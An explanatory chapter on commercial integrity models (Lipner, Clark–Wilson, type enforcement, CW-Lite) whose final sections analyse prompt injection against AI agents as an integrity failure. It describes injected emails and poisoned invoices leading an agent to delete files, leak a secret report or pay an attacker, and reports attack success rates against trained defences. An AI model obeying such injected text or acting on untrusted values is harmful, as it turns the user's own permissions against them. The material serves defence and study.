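These requirements are mostly about integrity, yet Lipner's first version used only secrecy labels. Production users had two compartments, one for production code and one for production data, while the program files had only the code compartment. A user's level therefore dominated a program's level. The user could run the program but not change it, because changing it would have been a write down, which the star-property forbids.

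This version was too rigid because an application developer could not run a program to repair the production database if it became inconsistent. The second version added integrity labels, which allowed Lipner to cut the secrecy compartments from five to three. It also added a repair role with the same labels as a production user.

In *Lipner's Model*, Young sets out the labels of the second version. Everything in the table below has the same secrecy rank, so only the compartments matter for secrecy. The integrity classes, from lowest to highest, are Low, Operational and System.

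| Subject or object | Secrecy compartments | Integrity class | Integrity compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production users | production | Low | production |
| Application developers | development | Low | development |
| System programmers | system development | Low | development |
| Code and data under test | development | Low | development |
| Production code | production | Operational | production |
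| Production data | production | Low | production |
| Software tools | none | Operational | development |
| System programs | none | System | production, development |
| System programs being modified | system development | Low | development |

Suppose the firm needs a new payroll program.

1. *Writing.* A developer writes it with the software tools, such as a compiler. The developer may run the tools because they have no secrecy compartments and their integrity dominates the developer's. The new program gets the developer's own labels.
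2. *Testing.* The developer tries it on invented salaries. The real payroll records are in the production compartment, so the developer can neither read nor change them. If the test needs real records, a *system controller* has to transfer a copy to development.
3. *Installation.* A system controller relabels the program as production code. This replaces the development compartment with the production one in both labels and raises the integrity class from Low to Operational.
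4. *Use.* A payroll clerk can now run the program, because its integrity dominates the clerk's. The clerk cannot alter it, because Low does not dominate Operational. The payroll records have exactly the clerk's labels, so the clerk can read and change them.
5. *Correction.* If the program has a bug, the developer cannot touch the installed copy. The developer has to correct the version in development and ask a controller to install it again.

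The clerk cannot write a replacement program because the tools lack the production integrity compartment, so they are not trustworthy enough for a production user to run. System programmers can modify their own copies of system programs but cannot use the payroll program or its data.

Neither model's ordinary rules allow the third step. The development and production labels are incomparable, so no chain of ordinary programs can move the code from one to the other. Even without the compartments, the code's integrity would have to rise. Young points out that installing a program means changing an object's labels, which Bell–LaPadula and Biba provide no obvious way to do. Lipner therefore gave system controllers a special right to "downgrade". The name describes the change in secrecy, but the right also includes endorsement, since production users will rely on the program. The labels prevent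 anyone else from installing a program, but they do not ensure that the controller has tested it.

### The log at the bottom of the integrity order

The system log has to record everyone's work, but only managers and auditors should read it. Lipner gave the log a higher secrecy rank than ordinary users have, so they can write to it but not read it.

The modify rule then determines the log's integrity label. Developers and production users must both be able to write to the log but have no integrity compartment in common, so its label can only be Low with no compartments. This is the lowest integrity label in the firm, even though auditors need the log to catch tampering. Sandhu takes this as evidence of the limits of using information flow to protect integrity. The labels alone would let any developer overwrite the log. A separate restriction protects it by allowing users only to add entries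 at the end.

The scheme also depends on restrictions that labels don't express. For example, Sandhu mentions that nobody may be both an application programmer and a production user. Otherwise the same person could write a dishonest payroll program and run it on the real records once a controller had installed it. To enforce this rule, each person must have a single identity in the system. Clark and Wilson, who argued in 1987 that a lattice is not enough for commercial integrity, made such separation of duties a central part of their model.

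### What the second label costs

Lipner's two secrecy ranks and three secrecy compartments give 2 × 2³ = 16 secrecy labels. The three integrity classes and two integrity compartments give 3 × 2² = 12 integrity labels, so there are 16 × 12 = 192 possible pairs. By Sandhu's count, the scheme uses only 9 of them.

Choosing those nine correctly is harder than it looks. Young's table gives managers and auditors both integrity compartments, which seems reasonable for people who oversee both development and production, but the log has none. Under strict integrity, the log's label therefore does not dominate theirs and they cannot read it, which would defeat the fifth requirement. The University of Illinois slides give managers no integrity compartments, so managers can read everything. An administrator who assigns both kinds of label has to remember that removing a compartment from a reader's integrity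 label lets them read more, while removing one from their secrecy label lets them read less.

Labels are also hard to apply in businesses, which rarely grant access based on clearances, as Ray (2018) notes in *Mandatory Access Control for Integrity*. Modelling a business's practices with labels takes many levels and categories, and their number is hard to control because different parts of the firm create new ones independently.

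Biba expected such policies to become less inconvenient as programmers got used to them. Familiarity would help people choose the right level for a job, but the closed directories in the example would stay closed. Someone at Secret and Middle who needs a fact from a Low bulletin would still have to get an exception or do without it.

A system with both labels also needs two kinds of exception. Suppose a program has read a war plan and a web page and has written a summary, which is therefore secret and untrusted. Before a trusted public program can use the summary, someone has to *declassify* it, which lowers its secrecy label, and someone has to *endorse* it, which raises its integrity label. These are different judgements, because an intelligence officer may be able to tell that the text reveals no secrets without knowing whether its facts are right, and an engineer who can check the facts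 may not recognise a secret.

A system can check secrecy and integrity together by comparing pairs of labels, but it has to record separately which half of the comparison each trusted program may ignore. A print server, for example, needs to write to a lower secrecy level. If the system exempted it from the whole comparison, a bug in the server could also overwrite the route database.

Biba proposed something close to this in an appendix to the MITRE report. His proposal divides the kernel's special operations into groups and gives each group its own *capability*, which works like a key. A trusted program, such as the one that manages printing, gets only the keys for the operations it needs.

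## Can a lattice capture what businesses mean by integrity?

Lipner's labels prevented a payroll clerk from altering the payroll program, but they let the clerk change the payroll records with any program in production. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that such labels left out most of what a business means by integrity. They said that a firm protects its accounts by controlling which programs change them and by dividing each job among several people, and that a lattice can express neither. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprinted Clark and Wilson's paper with several replies.

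### Two safeguards older than computers

Bookkeepers once had to write in ink and correct a mistake with a new entry, so an erasure was a sign of fraud. In double-entry bookkeeping, anyone who enters a cheque in the cash account must also make a matching entry in accounts payable, and balancing the books reveals if either entry is missing. Clark and Wilson used the term *well-formed transaction* for a change that follows such rules, which keep the records consistent with one another.

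Consistent records can still be false. To keep them accurate, firms use *separation of duty*: they split a job into steps and give the steps to different people. Suppose a garage buys 50 tyres at $80 each. Tom places the order, Dick records the delivery and Harry records the supplier's invoice. An accountant pays the $4,000 only if the order, the delivery and the invoice match. If Harry did all four jobs, he could order tyres from a company he had invented, record a delivery that never came and pay himself, and the records would still match.

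Separation of duty fails if the people involved conspire. Clark and Wilson noted that a firm can make conspiracy risky by choosing at random who handles each step. They considered the most basic separation to be the one between the people who write or certify programs and those who run them on the real accounts. Lipner's scheme also needed this separation.

### Why compartments are not enough

Under the military rules, a user allowed to write to a file can write anything in it. Clark and Wilson wanted permissions that let a particular person run a particular program on particular data.

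Giving each clerk a separate compartment does not achieve this. Suppose the three files have the integrity labels (High, {orders}), (High, {deliveries}) and (High, {invoices}), and each clerk has the same label as the file he keeps. The clerks cannot alter one another's records. But the payment program has to read all three files, so under strict integrity its label can be no higher than their meet, (High, {}), and it can write payments only to a file at that label or below. Each clerk's label dominates the payment file's label, so any clerk could write a payment into the file without using the program.

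### Certified programs and protected data

Clark and Wilson's model has four parts:

- A *constrained data item* (CDI) is data that the integrity policy protects, such as the garage's orders and payments.
- An *unconstrained data item* (UDI) is any other data, such as whatever a clerk types.
- A *transformation procedure* (TP) is a program that changes CDIs from one valid state to another.
- An *integrity verification procedure* (IVP) checks that the CDIs are valid at the time it runs. Balancing the books is an example.

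If an integrity verification procedure (IVP) finds the data valid, and only transformation procedures (TPs) change it afterwards, the data stays valid however many changes they make. The argument is an induction like the one behind the Basic Security Theorem, but here the firm decides what "valid" means. It also assumes that TPs run one at a time, or as if they did, because the books do not balance halfway through a double entry.

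Nine rules support this argument. People have to check the certification rules (C), and the computer applies the enforcement rules (E).

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Every IVP correctly checks that the CDIs are valid. |
| C2 | Every TP turns valid CDIs into valid CDIs. The certifier lists the CDIs for which this holds. |
| C3 | The permissions under E2 respect separation of duty. |
| C4 | Every TP writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
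| C5 | A TP that takes in a UDI turns it into valid data or rejects it. |
| E1 | Only TPs change CDIs, and only the CDIs on their lists. |
| E2 | The system keeps a list of triples (user, TP, CDIs) and runs a TP only as a triple allows. |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a TP. |
| E4 | Only a certifier may change these lists, and certifiers may not run what they certify. |

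In the garage, one triple lets Tom run the ordering procedure on the orders, and another lets Dick run the delivery procedure on the deliveries. A third lets the accountant run the payment procedure, which compares the three records and blocks payment if the invoice is for 60 tyres.

The payment procedure has to check for the three records itself, because the E rules do not prevent payment before the other steps are complete. The required order of events is therefore part of the procedure's code. Clark and Wilson regarded this as a weakness. Certification is complex and error-prone, and someone has to repeat it after every change to a program, so they hoped later research would move more of the work to the E rules.

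Clark and Wilson later described separation of duty as probably the least understood part of their model. Like Lipner's scheme, it requires each person to have a single identity, but a computer cannot tell whether two user accounts belong to the same person. The firm has to check this when it registers users, for example by requiring two employees to approve each new account. Clark and Wilson also stressed that an integrity verification procedure (IVP) should compare the data with the outside world, for example by counting the tyres in the storeroom as well as checking the books. Participants in the 1987 workshop that Katzke and Ruthberg documented judged the model a useful first approximation, but not fully consistent or complete.

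### Make it valid or reject it

Everything a clerk types starts as an unconstrained data item (UDI). Rule C5 lets a transformation procedure (TP) turn this input into trusted data, but the TP must handle every possible value correctly, including values that no honest clerk would enter.

Strict integrity forbids this step because no program may both read a Low keyboard and write to the High orders file. According to Clark and Wilson, Biba's model left such conversions to a security officer or a trusted process. They found this unrealistic because data entry is the most common thing a business system does. Their model still has two integrity levels, with UDIs below CDIs, but it makes endorsement a normal operation and sets a condition for it.

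William Murray, also of Ernst & Whinney, described how a business system called AAS met the condition in three ways:

1. The program compares the input with built-in expectations. A field must have the right length and characters, for instance, and a new account number must not duplicate an existing one.
2. The program shows the user what a code stands for. If a clerk types a customer number, the screen shows the customer's name and address and asks whether they are right.
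3. Before changing the database, the program summarises the whole transaction and asks for a final confirmation.

The second and third checks catch a clerk's honest mistakes, but they don't stop a clerk from confirming a delivery that never happened. To catch that, the garage also needs to compare the confirmation with an invoice and an order written by other people.

### Lee and Shockley's replies

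Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems and William Shockley of Gemini Computers answered that label-based systems could enforce most of these rules. Both treated a TP as a partially trusted subject, with separate limits on what it could view and what it could alter, like those in Bell's version of the secrecy model.

Lee's labels were sets of integrity categories, which work like compartments. In his scheme, a subject may write to an object only if the subject's *alter-maximum* contains all the object's categories. It may read an object if the object has all the categories in the subject's *view-minimum*. (It may also read an object that has all the categories in its alter-maximum.)

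In the garage, Tom would have the category {ordering clerk} and the orders file would have {orders}, so Tom could not write to the file directly. The ordering procedure would have the view-minimum {ordering clerk} and the alter-maximum {orders}, so it could take Tom's input and record an order. Administrators would separate duties by never giving one person two conflicting roles. Nobody could tamper with a certified procedure, because nobody could log in with the category that protects production programs.

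The payment procedure is harder to fit in. The orders, deliveries and invoices have no category in common, so the procedure's view-minimum would have to be empty, which would let it read anything, including Tom's raw typing. Lee admitted that his scheme could not limit a procedure to reading several chosen types of data. One of his remedies was to add a small trusted program for each type. These programs would copy the three records into a new category, {matching}, and the payment procedure would read only that. The garage would then have three more programs to certify. Lee's rules also kept the clerk from seeing that a procedure had finished, because users could not read what procedures wrote.

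Shockley gave every CDI its own integrity category and its own secrecy category. A TP's label listed the CDIs it was certified for, and each run of the TP received labels for only the CDIs it needed. The labels therefore enforced rule E1, so even a faulty payment program could not access the payroll.

However, labels could not fully enforce E2. Clark had insisted that a firm must be able to let someone run procedure A on item 1 and procedure B on item 2, but not procedure A on item 2. Shockley's labels could not make this distinction, so he kept the triples in a separate table, which the system consulted before starting a procedure. Every TP in his design was a trusted subject, which he called "probably the most disconcerting notion" in his paper.

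These replies show that a firm could run the Clark–Wilson model on a computer built for military labels, a useful result because Clark and Wilson had hoped that one system could serve both markets. But Shockley observed that some such design was virtually certain to exist, because trusted subjects can always handle whatever a lattice does not allow. In both schemes, certified programs and carefully chosen permissions provide the controls that Clark and Wilson had said a lattice could not provide.

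### How many programs need an exemption?

Boebert and Kain had objected to integrity levels in 1985, in a paper that Katzke and Ruthberg also reprinted. Their example was a program that adds a classification to each page of a document before an output program prints it. If marked and unmarked pages have the same integrity level, any program that can write unmarked pages can also tamper with marked ones. If marked pages have a higher level, the marking program has to write up, so it needs an exemption. When integrity rises at each step towards the printer, every program along the way needs an exemption.

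Lee showed that his categories could handle this example, but only by making both the marking program and the output program partially trusted. Boebert and Kain preferred *type enforcement*, which gives each group of programs a list of the types of data it may use:

| Programs | Unmarked pages | Marked pages |
|---|---|---|
| User's programs | read and change | no access |
| Marking program | read | read and change |
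| Output program | no access | read |

Under type enforcement, neither type ranks above the other, so no program needs an exemption. Someone still has to verify that the marking program chooses the right classification. Strict integrity guarantees that no path leads upward. Type enforcement has no such general guarantee, so anyone who wants to know where data can travel has to trace the paths through the table.

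### Declared filters in CW-Lite

SELinux uses an extended form of type enforcement. Its basic policy had more than 5,000 rules in 2004, far too many for anyone to trace information-flow paths by hand. *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications* (Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer, 2006) presents tools for tracing these paths and proposes CW-Lite, a weaker form of the Clark–Wilson model.

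They started from two observations. Hardly anyone had formally verified their programs as the Clark–Wilson model seemed to require, and most trusted programs receive untrusted input at only a few places. CW-Lite therefore requires a filter only where untrusted input can arrive. Let I be an *interface*, a place where a program opens a source of input such as a file or network connection. If information can flow from subject s₁ to subject s₂ through I, then:

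either s₂ filters the input at I, or il(s₁) ≥ il(s₂).

The second condition is Biba's, so CW-Lite amounts to strict integrity with exceptions at declared interfaces.

A web server, for example, reads its configuration file and accepts connections from untrusted clients. The programmer marks the call that accepts a connection, and SELinux grants the extra permission to use the network only while that call runs. The server opens its configuration file under its ordinary permissions, which allow only trusted sources. If the exemption covered the whole program, the server could also take its configuration from an untrusted source.

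Shankar and colleagues tested this on OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program whose designers had already separated its privileged parts from the rest. The privileged parts needed filters at only three interfaces: new connections, commands from the unprivileged part, and the terminal that carries the output of the user's shell. The standard policy allowed much more. For example, it let 200 kinds of untrusted process write to terminal devices that the privileged parts had permission to read but never used. The researchers removed that permission and several others like it.

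The tools Shankar and colleagues built check that a programmer has declared a filter, not that the filter works. A programmer could mark an interface as filtered and then accept any input. Shankar and colleagues wrote that CW-Lite provides integrity equivalent to Clark–Wilson, but this is true only of flows between processes. An administrator can use CW-Lite to find where rule C5 applies, but somebody still has to establish that the program obeys it.

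### Raising integrity and lowering secrecy

A program that lowers the secrecy level of data must be certified to release only what the new readers may learn, while one that raises the integrity level must be certified to accept only data fit for the programs that will rely on it, whatever input it receives.

A filter that accepts Low input and writes High data can be harder to trust than a program that removes secrets from military reports, partly because attackers can often write the filter's input themselves. The military's own staff usually write the reports, although a Trojan horse may have tampered with the text. A web server must handle anything a stranger sends, including input designed to exploit a bug in the filter. If the exploit succeeds, the attacker gains the filter's right to write High data.

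The input may also lack the evidence needed to check it. "50 tyres delivered" looks the same whether or not the tyres arrived, so a program needs another source to validate the claim. Someone reviewing a report for release has the whole text to examine, even if its implications are hard to see.

Exceptions to integrity rules also take more work to review than exceptions to secrecy rules. Shankar and colleagues point out that flows from low to high integrity are common, since every user request is one, while the flows that secrecy rules forbid are uncommon. An officer may have time to read each report before its release, but nobody can read every request to a busy server.

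Nobody can take back a secret once it is released, but a business can often correct false information it has accepted. If the garage discovers a false delivery, it can correct its records, though it may not recover the money. Some input is also easy to validate. A program can safely let a clerk choose from a list of approved suppliers, because the firm has already checked every option. Free text is much harder to validate, since no list covers everything someone might write.

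### What labels can enforce alone

If no program is exempt from the rules, integrity labels can keep all Low data out of High files, but a business that accepts orders from customers cannot work that way. If it exempts a few certified procedures, labels can still force every change to the orders through those procedures and keep the procedures away from the payroll. Labels can also stop "superzapping", in which someone uses a utility program to edit stored data directly. The workshop's participants noted that this attack defeats the Clark–Wilson rules if the underlying system does not protect the data.

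Labels cannot show whether a permitted change is correct, and fixed labels do not record who carried out the earlier steps of a job. Suppose any clerk at the garage may do any step, but nobody may do two steps for the same order. Tom, Dick and Harry then need identical labels. Whether Dick may record a delivery depends on whether he placed that order, so a program has to check the records, and someone has to certify that program.

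## Why is prompt injection mostly an integrity problem?

A payment program can reject an invoice for 60 tyres when the order was for 50, because its programmer knew which fields to compare. AI agents read emails, web pages and documents that have no fixed fields, and anyone who can write to those sources can put instructions in them.

### What an agent does with text

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An *AI agent* combines a language model with *tools*, which are functions for doing things such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, deleting a file or sending a payment. Costa and colleagues describe how the two work together:

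1. The agent's software gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool.
3. If the model requests a call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The software gives the model the whole conversation again, and the cycle continues until the model produces an answer.

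The model's *context* is the text it receives in each cycle. The software marks which parts came from the developer, the user and the tools, but joins them all into a single string.

Suppose Dick asks his agent to summarise his new emails, and one from Harry contains an instruction to delete Dick's project folder. The model may request the deletion as if Dick had asked for it. This is *prompt injection*, an attack in which an AI model follows instructions contained in text that it reads as data. In a *direct* injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent's own prompt. Harry's attack is *indirect*, because the instructions arrive in material that the agent fetches while it works. Dick has done nothing unusual and may never see the instruction. The rest of this section is about indirect injection, which is the main danger for agents with tools.

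Databases had a similar weakness. Some websites pasted a visitor's input straight into a database command, so visitors could add commands of their own. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the input, so that the database could treat the input only as data. As Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the solution did not come from getting better at recognising malicious input. It works because database commands have a formal grammar, whereas ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and a model learns in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

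### The agent as a subject

In Biba's terms, the language model with its current context is a subject acting for Dick. Emails, web pages, files and stored memories are objects, which the language model observes when their text enters its context. A tool call that changes something is a modification. The request for the call can also count as an object that the language model writes, with an integrity level that depends on how much harm a wrong call would do. A request to delete a folder, for example, would be High.

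Narisetty and colleagues treat the developer's instructions and the user's request as High and everything else as Low, including tool results, stored memory and messages from other agents. They warn that trusting the user's request can be a mistake, since someone may trick Dick into pasting in text that Harry wrote. Costa and colleagues also let some tool results count as trusted, such as records from a company's own database.

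The *context label* combines the labels of everything in the context. If the context contains the items m₁, …, mₙ, its integrity level in Biba's order is

il(context) = the meet of il(m₁), …, il(mₙ),

and the software runs a tool call t only if

il(context) ≥ il(t).

While the context holds only the developer's instructions and Dick's request, its label is High and the agent may delete a folder. Once Harry's email enters the context, the label falls to Low and the software blocks the deletion.

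One label covers the whole context because nobody can reliably tell which parts of it influenced the model's output. An ordinary program can load a file as data without running anything in it, but any text in a language model's context may work as an instruction. Biba counted running a program as a way of reading it, and for a language model the reverse is nearly true as well.

### Low-integrity text, high-integrity action

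Prompt injection can be treated as an integrity problem because it starts when low-integrity text influences an action that needs high integrity. Biba would have classed this as an external, indirect threat, like the subroutine that Harry planted in a shared library. Harry has no permission to delete Dick's folder, so he has a program with that permission delete it for him. Checking who made the request does not help, because the request comes from Dick's own agent and carries Dick's rights.

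Low-integrity text can do harm even if it contains no instructions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put a different bank account on the invoice. Even if the agent ignores every instruction in the document and carries out the user's plan in the right order, it pays the attacker. A filter that looks for suspicious commands could miss this attack. An integrity rule catches it if the remembered details keep the invoice's Low label until Tuesday, because a Low value would then determine where the money goes.

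### Four cases

To test whether injection is "mostly" an integrity problem, suppose an agent's software can enforce two rules. The secrecy rule forbids sending information to anyone not cleared for it. The integrity rule forbids any *consequential action*, such as deleting a file or sending an email, while the context is Low.

| Case | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
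| An injection deletes files and reveals nothing | allows it | refuses | integrity |
| An injection emails a secret to the attacker | refuses | refuses | both |
| The model leaks a secret by its own mistake | refuses | allows it | secrecy |
| A poisoned page makes a summary false | allows it | allows it | neither |

In the first case, Harry's web page causes the agent to delete Dick's project files. Harry learns nothing, so the secrecy rule does not apply. The full Bell–LaPadula rules would not reliably help either, because they permit the deletion if the files are at least as secret as the context. If the files are less secret, the star-property blocks the deletion, but it would also do so if Dick himself had asked. The integrity rule distinguishes Harry's attack from Dick's request because it blocks the deletion only when untrusted text is in the context.

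Payments work the same way. AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for testing agents against injections, includes a bill with an injected instruction to send money to the attacker. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares the agent with a reference version that follows the intended plan. The reference version makes at most one payment, while the hijacked agent pays the attacker and then the bill. A list of approved payees can block a payment to a stranger, but not a second payment to a company on the list.

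In the second case, Harry's email causes the agent to try to send him a Secret report. The secrecy rule blocks the email because Harry is not cleared for the report. The integrity rule also blocks it, because sending an email is a consequential action and the context is Low. Costa and colleagues note that a secrecy rule alone limits the injection's effects but does not prevent it. The hijacked agent could still delete the report, or send it to a cleared colleague who was never meant to receive it.

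The integrity rule works only if the designer has classed every call that can carry information out as consequential. Even a web search, which looks harmless, may have effects that outsiders can see. Some information also leaks despite both rules. Costa and colleagues prove that their system controls direct copying of data, but an observer may still learn a little from which tools the agent calls, an implicit flow of the kind that Denning described. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid almost every outwardly visible call after the agent has read a secret.

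The third case involves no attacker. Dick asks the agent to send a salary list to Tom in accounts, and the model selects another Tom, who works for a different company. Dick's request, the address book and the list are all High, so the integrity rule allows the email. The secrecy rule blocks it because the second Tom is not allowed to read the list. If the second Tom worked in the same accounts department, the secrecy rule would also allow the email, despite the mistake.

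Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misread requests and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trusted. They also write that if a system checks integrity but not secrecy, a forbidden disclosure can happen only in a trusted context and can therefore be presumed intentional. That presumption is reasonable when the concern is attackers, but the model could still disclose something by mistake. Biba assumed that somebody had already shown a High program to be correct, which nobody has done for a language model. Such mistakes are a good reason to give agents secrecy rules, but they don't count against the claim that prompt injection is mostly an integrity problem, because they involve no injection.

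In the fourth case, Dick asks for a summary of a web page about a bridge, and Harry has altered the page so that the summary gives the wrong weight limit. The agent reveals no secret and takes no consequential action, so neither rule blocks it. Narisetty and colleagues list such harms among the limits of any defence that checks only actions. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, although their design would allow checking them.

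The false summary is still a failure of integrity because Low data has reached a person who may rely on it. Strict integrity would prevent this by keeping the page out of the context, but then Dick would get no summary. The software could instead mark the summary as Low, which would warn Dick without correcting the number.

For some tasks, an integrity rule on the output works better. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a trusted database of publications. The agent acts by writing short programs, and a checker rejects any program that could write an entry from elsewhere. The agent therefore cannot invent a reference, though it can still leave out an important one. This rule would not work for most summaries, because they have no equivalent database of approved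 sentences.

### The case for giving secrecy equal weight

All three injections in the table start with low-integrity text, and the secrecy rule stops only one of them. This supports calling prompt injection mostly an integrity problem, as a description of how it works. The table doesn't show which attacks are most common or most damaging, and a company may reasonably care more about that.

Data theft is a standard goal of prompt injection. *FrontierBreach*, a test of leading models by the security vendor PromptArmor, measures it alongside ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker take data without the user doing anything. Girrens and Wang list three goals for an attacker: changing the agent's plan, feeding false values into its actions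 and disclosing confidential information. The first two concern integrity and the third concerns secrecy, but the list doesn't show how common each kind of attack is.

Security can be defined entirely by what an agent leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also compares the real agent with a reference agent. The real agent is secure if an injection never lets the attacker distinguish two values of the user's data that the reference agent would have kept indistinguishable. Like noninterference, this definition compares what an observer can learn in two situations. The stolen report is a breach under this definition, but an injected deletion from which the attacker learns nothing is not.

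A better argument for secrecy rules is that integrity rules need so many exceptions. Dick may want his agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to his calendar, which means letting an untrusted email lead to a consequential action. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but attackers can try to mislead the user, and people who see many requests get tired of checking them. If Dick approves the wrong request, a secrecy rule can still keep the Secret report from reaching Harry.

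Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops security tools for agents, also found that most defences of this type control actions well but handle data theft poorly. An agent that reads confidential files and can send messages therefore needs secrecy rules as much as integrity rules, even though the attack begins with a failure of integrity. Secrecy rules add very little for an agent that maintains a public website and holds no secrets.

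### Three designs and three policies

Designers of agents face the choice Biba described in 1977. A trusted subject can avoid untrusted data, lose authority after reading it, or keep its authority and handle the data carefully.

| Agent design | Closest Biba policy | Effect of untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that never reads untrusted text | strict integrity | The planner keeps its authority, and other components handle the text. |
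| A context label that falls on reading | low-water mark for subjects | The agent can go on reading but can no longer take consequential actions. |
| A model trained to ignore injected commands | ring policy | The agent keeps all its authority. |

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, uses the first design. A model called the planner receives the user's request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A conventional program then carries out the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. The planner never receives the tools' results, so an instruction in an email cannot change the plan.

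Girrens and Wang cite Biba for the flow of data in general, not for this policy, so comparing such a planner with strict integrity is an interpretation. The nearest published comparison concerns an agent's memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a rule that ties a memory's authority to its origin, and traces the rule to Biba's bans on reading down and writing up. In that system, at least two independent parties must agree to raise a memory's authority, an idea the paper credits to Clark and Wilson's separation of duty.

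Isolating the planner does not make the whole agent follow strict integrity, because the program that carries out the plan still reads the invoice and may copy the attacker's account number into a payment. In Biba's terms, this program is a second subject, and after reading Low data it should not be able to write a High payment request. SPA therefore also checks the labels of the values that go into each call. Isolation also limits what the agent can do, because some plans cannot be written in advance. If Dick asks his agent to complete the tasks on today's to-do list, the planner needs the contents of the list.

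Narisetty and colleagues write that when a model reads untrusted data, its effective integrity drops and it may no longer authorise a high-integrity action. They identify this with Biba's low-water mark, and it has the same drawback that Biba described. After reading a single email from a stranger, the agent can no longer send a message or delete a file, even if Dick asked it to. Starting a new conversation with an empty context restores the agent's authority, just as restarting a program did in Biba's model.

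*ClawMMU* (2026) applies the low-water mark to an agent's memory. A new memory gets the lowest authority of anything that went into it, so a note based on Dick's request and Harry's email is only as trustworthy as the email. ADEPT-50 labelled new files in the same way, but for secrecy. *ClawMMU* identifies two difficulties that older operating systems did not face. An untrusted model writes the new data, and restoring an agent to a saved state could bring back permissions withdrawn since then.

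The third comparison, with the ring policy, is also an interpretation that does not come from the papers on agents. Developers train a model on examples of injections so that it will treat instructions in emails and web pages as mere text. The model may then read anything and still call any tool. Biba wanted programs verified before they were given this freedom. Nobody can verify a language model in this way, so the evidence for trusting it comes from attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed.

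### How often do attacks on trained models succeed?

Developers reported much lower rates in 2026 than before. The figures below for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as reported by The Decoder, and those for GPT-5.6 come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Cross gives the result for GPT-6 Sol. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode that replaces requests for user approval with an automatic safety check.

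| System | Tester | Measure | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | average over indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, a security firm | after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser | Anthropic | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Code | a firm hired by Anthropic | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | 0.00% |
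| Claude Code | Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher | small sample | roughly 60–80% |

The tests used different attacks and tasks, so the table does not show how the models rank. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Direct attacks now succeed much less often than indirect ones. They worked about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% against GPT-6 Sol.

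The two results for Claude Code are the most informative because they concern the same product. The hired firm ran a fixed set of scenarios, while Rehberger designed an attack specifically for Claude Code. Rehberger's sample was too small to give a precise success rate, but it shows that a score of zero did not mean the agent was safe. Narisetty and colleagues report a similar pattern in earlier research. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences based on training, prompting or filtering, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

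Attackers can also try again. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of the older Claude Opus 4.5 in which attacks on a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. Repetition made success much more likely, although in some scenarios the attacks seem to have kept failing however often they were tried.

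The success of an attack also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the last figure to 57.1%.

Outside tests are less encouraging than the AI companies' own. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (June 2026) describes a review of 100 agents in commercial use, which found that only 11% withstood a single hostile document. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed. The review tested whole products, which may use older models or give them more access than they need. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

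Training on more attacks can make agents easier to hijack, according to research that Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. A large collection may be mostly versions of one attack, which teach a model little about other attacks.

The ring-like design is therefore much stronger than it was in 2025, but it still does not meet the ring policy's assumption that High programs can safely handle any input. Whether a failure rate of 2 or 3% is acceptable depends on the agent's tools, because a successful injection lets the attacker use all of them. That rate may be tolerable for an agent that looks up train times, but it is too high for one that can make payments and reads messages from anyone, since an attacker can choose the attack and repeat it.

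Training has one advantage over rules about actions. If Harry's page contains an instruction to misstate the bridge's weight limit, a well-trained model may ignore the instruction and summarise the rest of the page correctly. But if the page just gives the wrong limit, there is no instruction to ignore, and the model will probably repeat the error.

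## How well do integrity labels protect AI agents?

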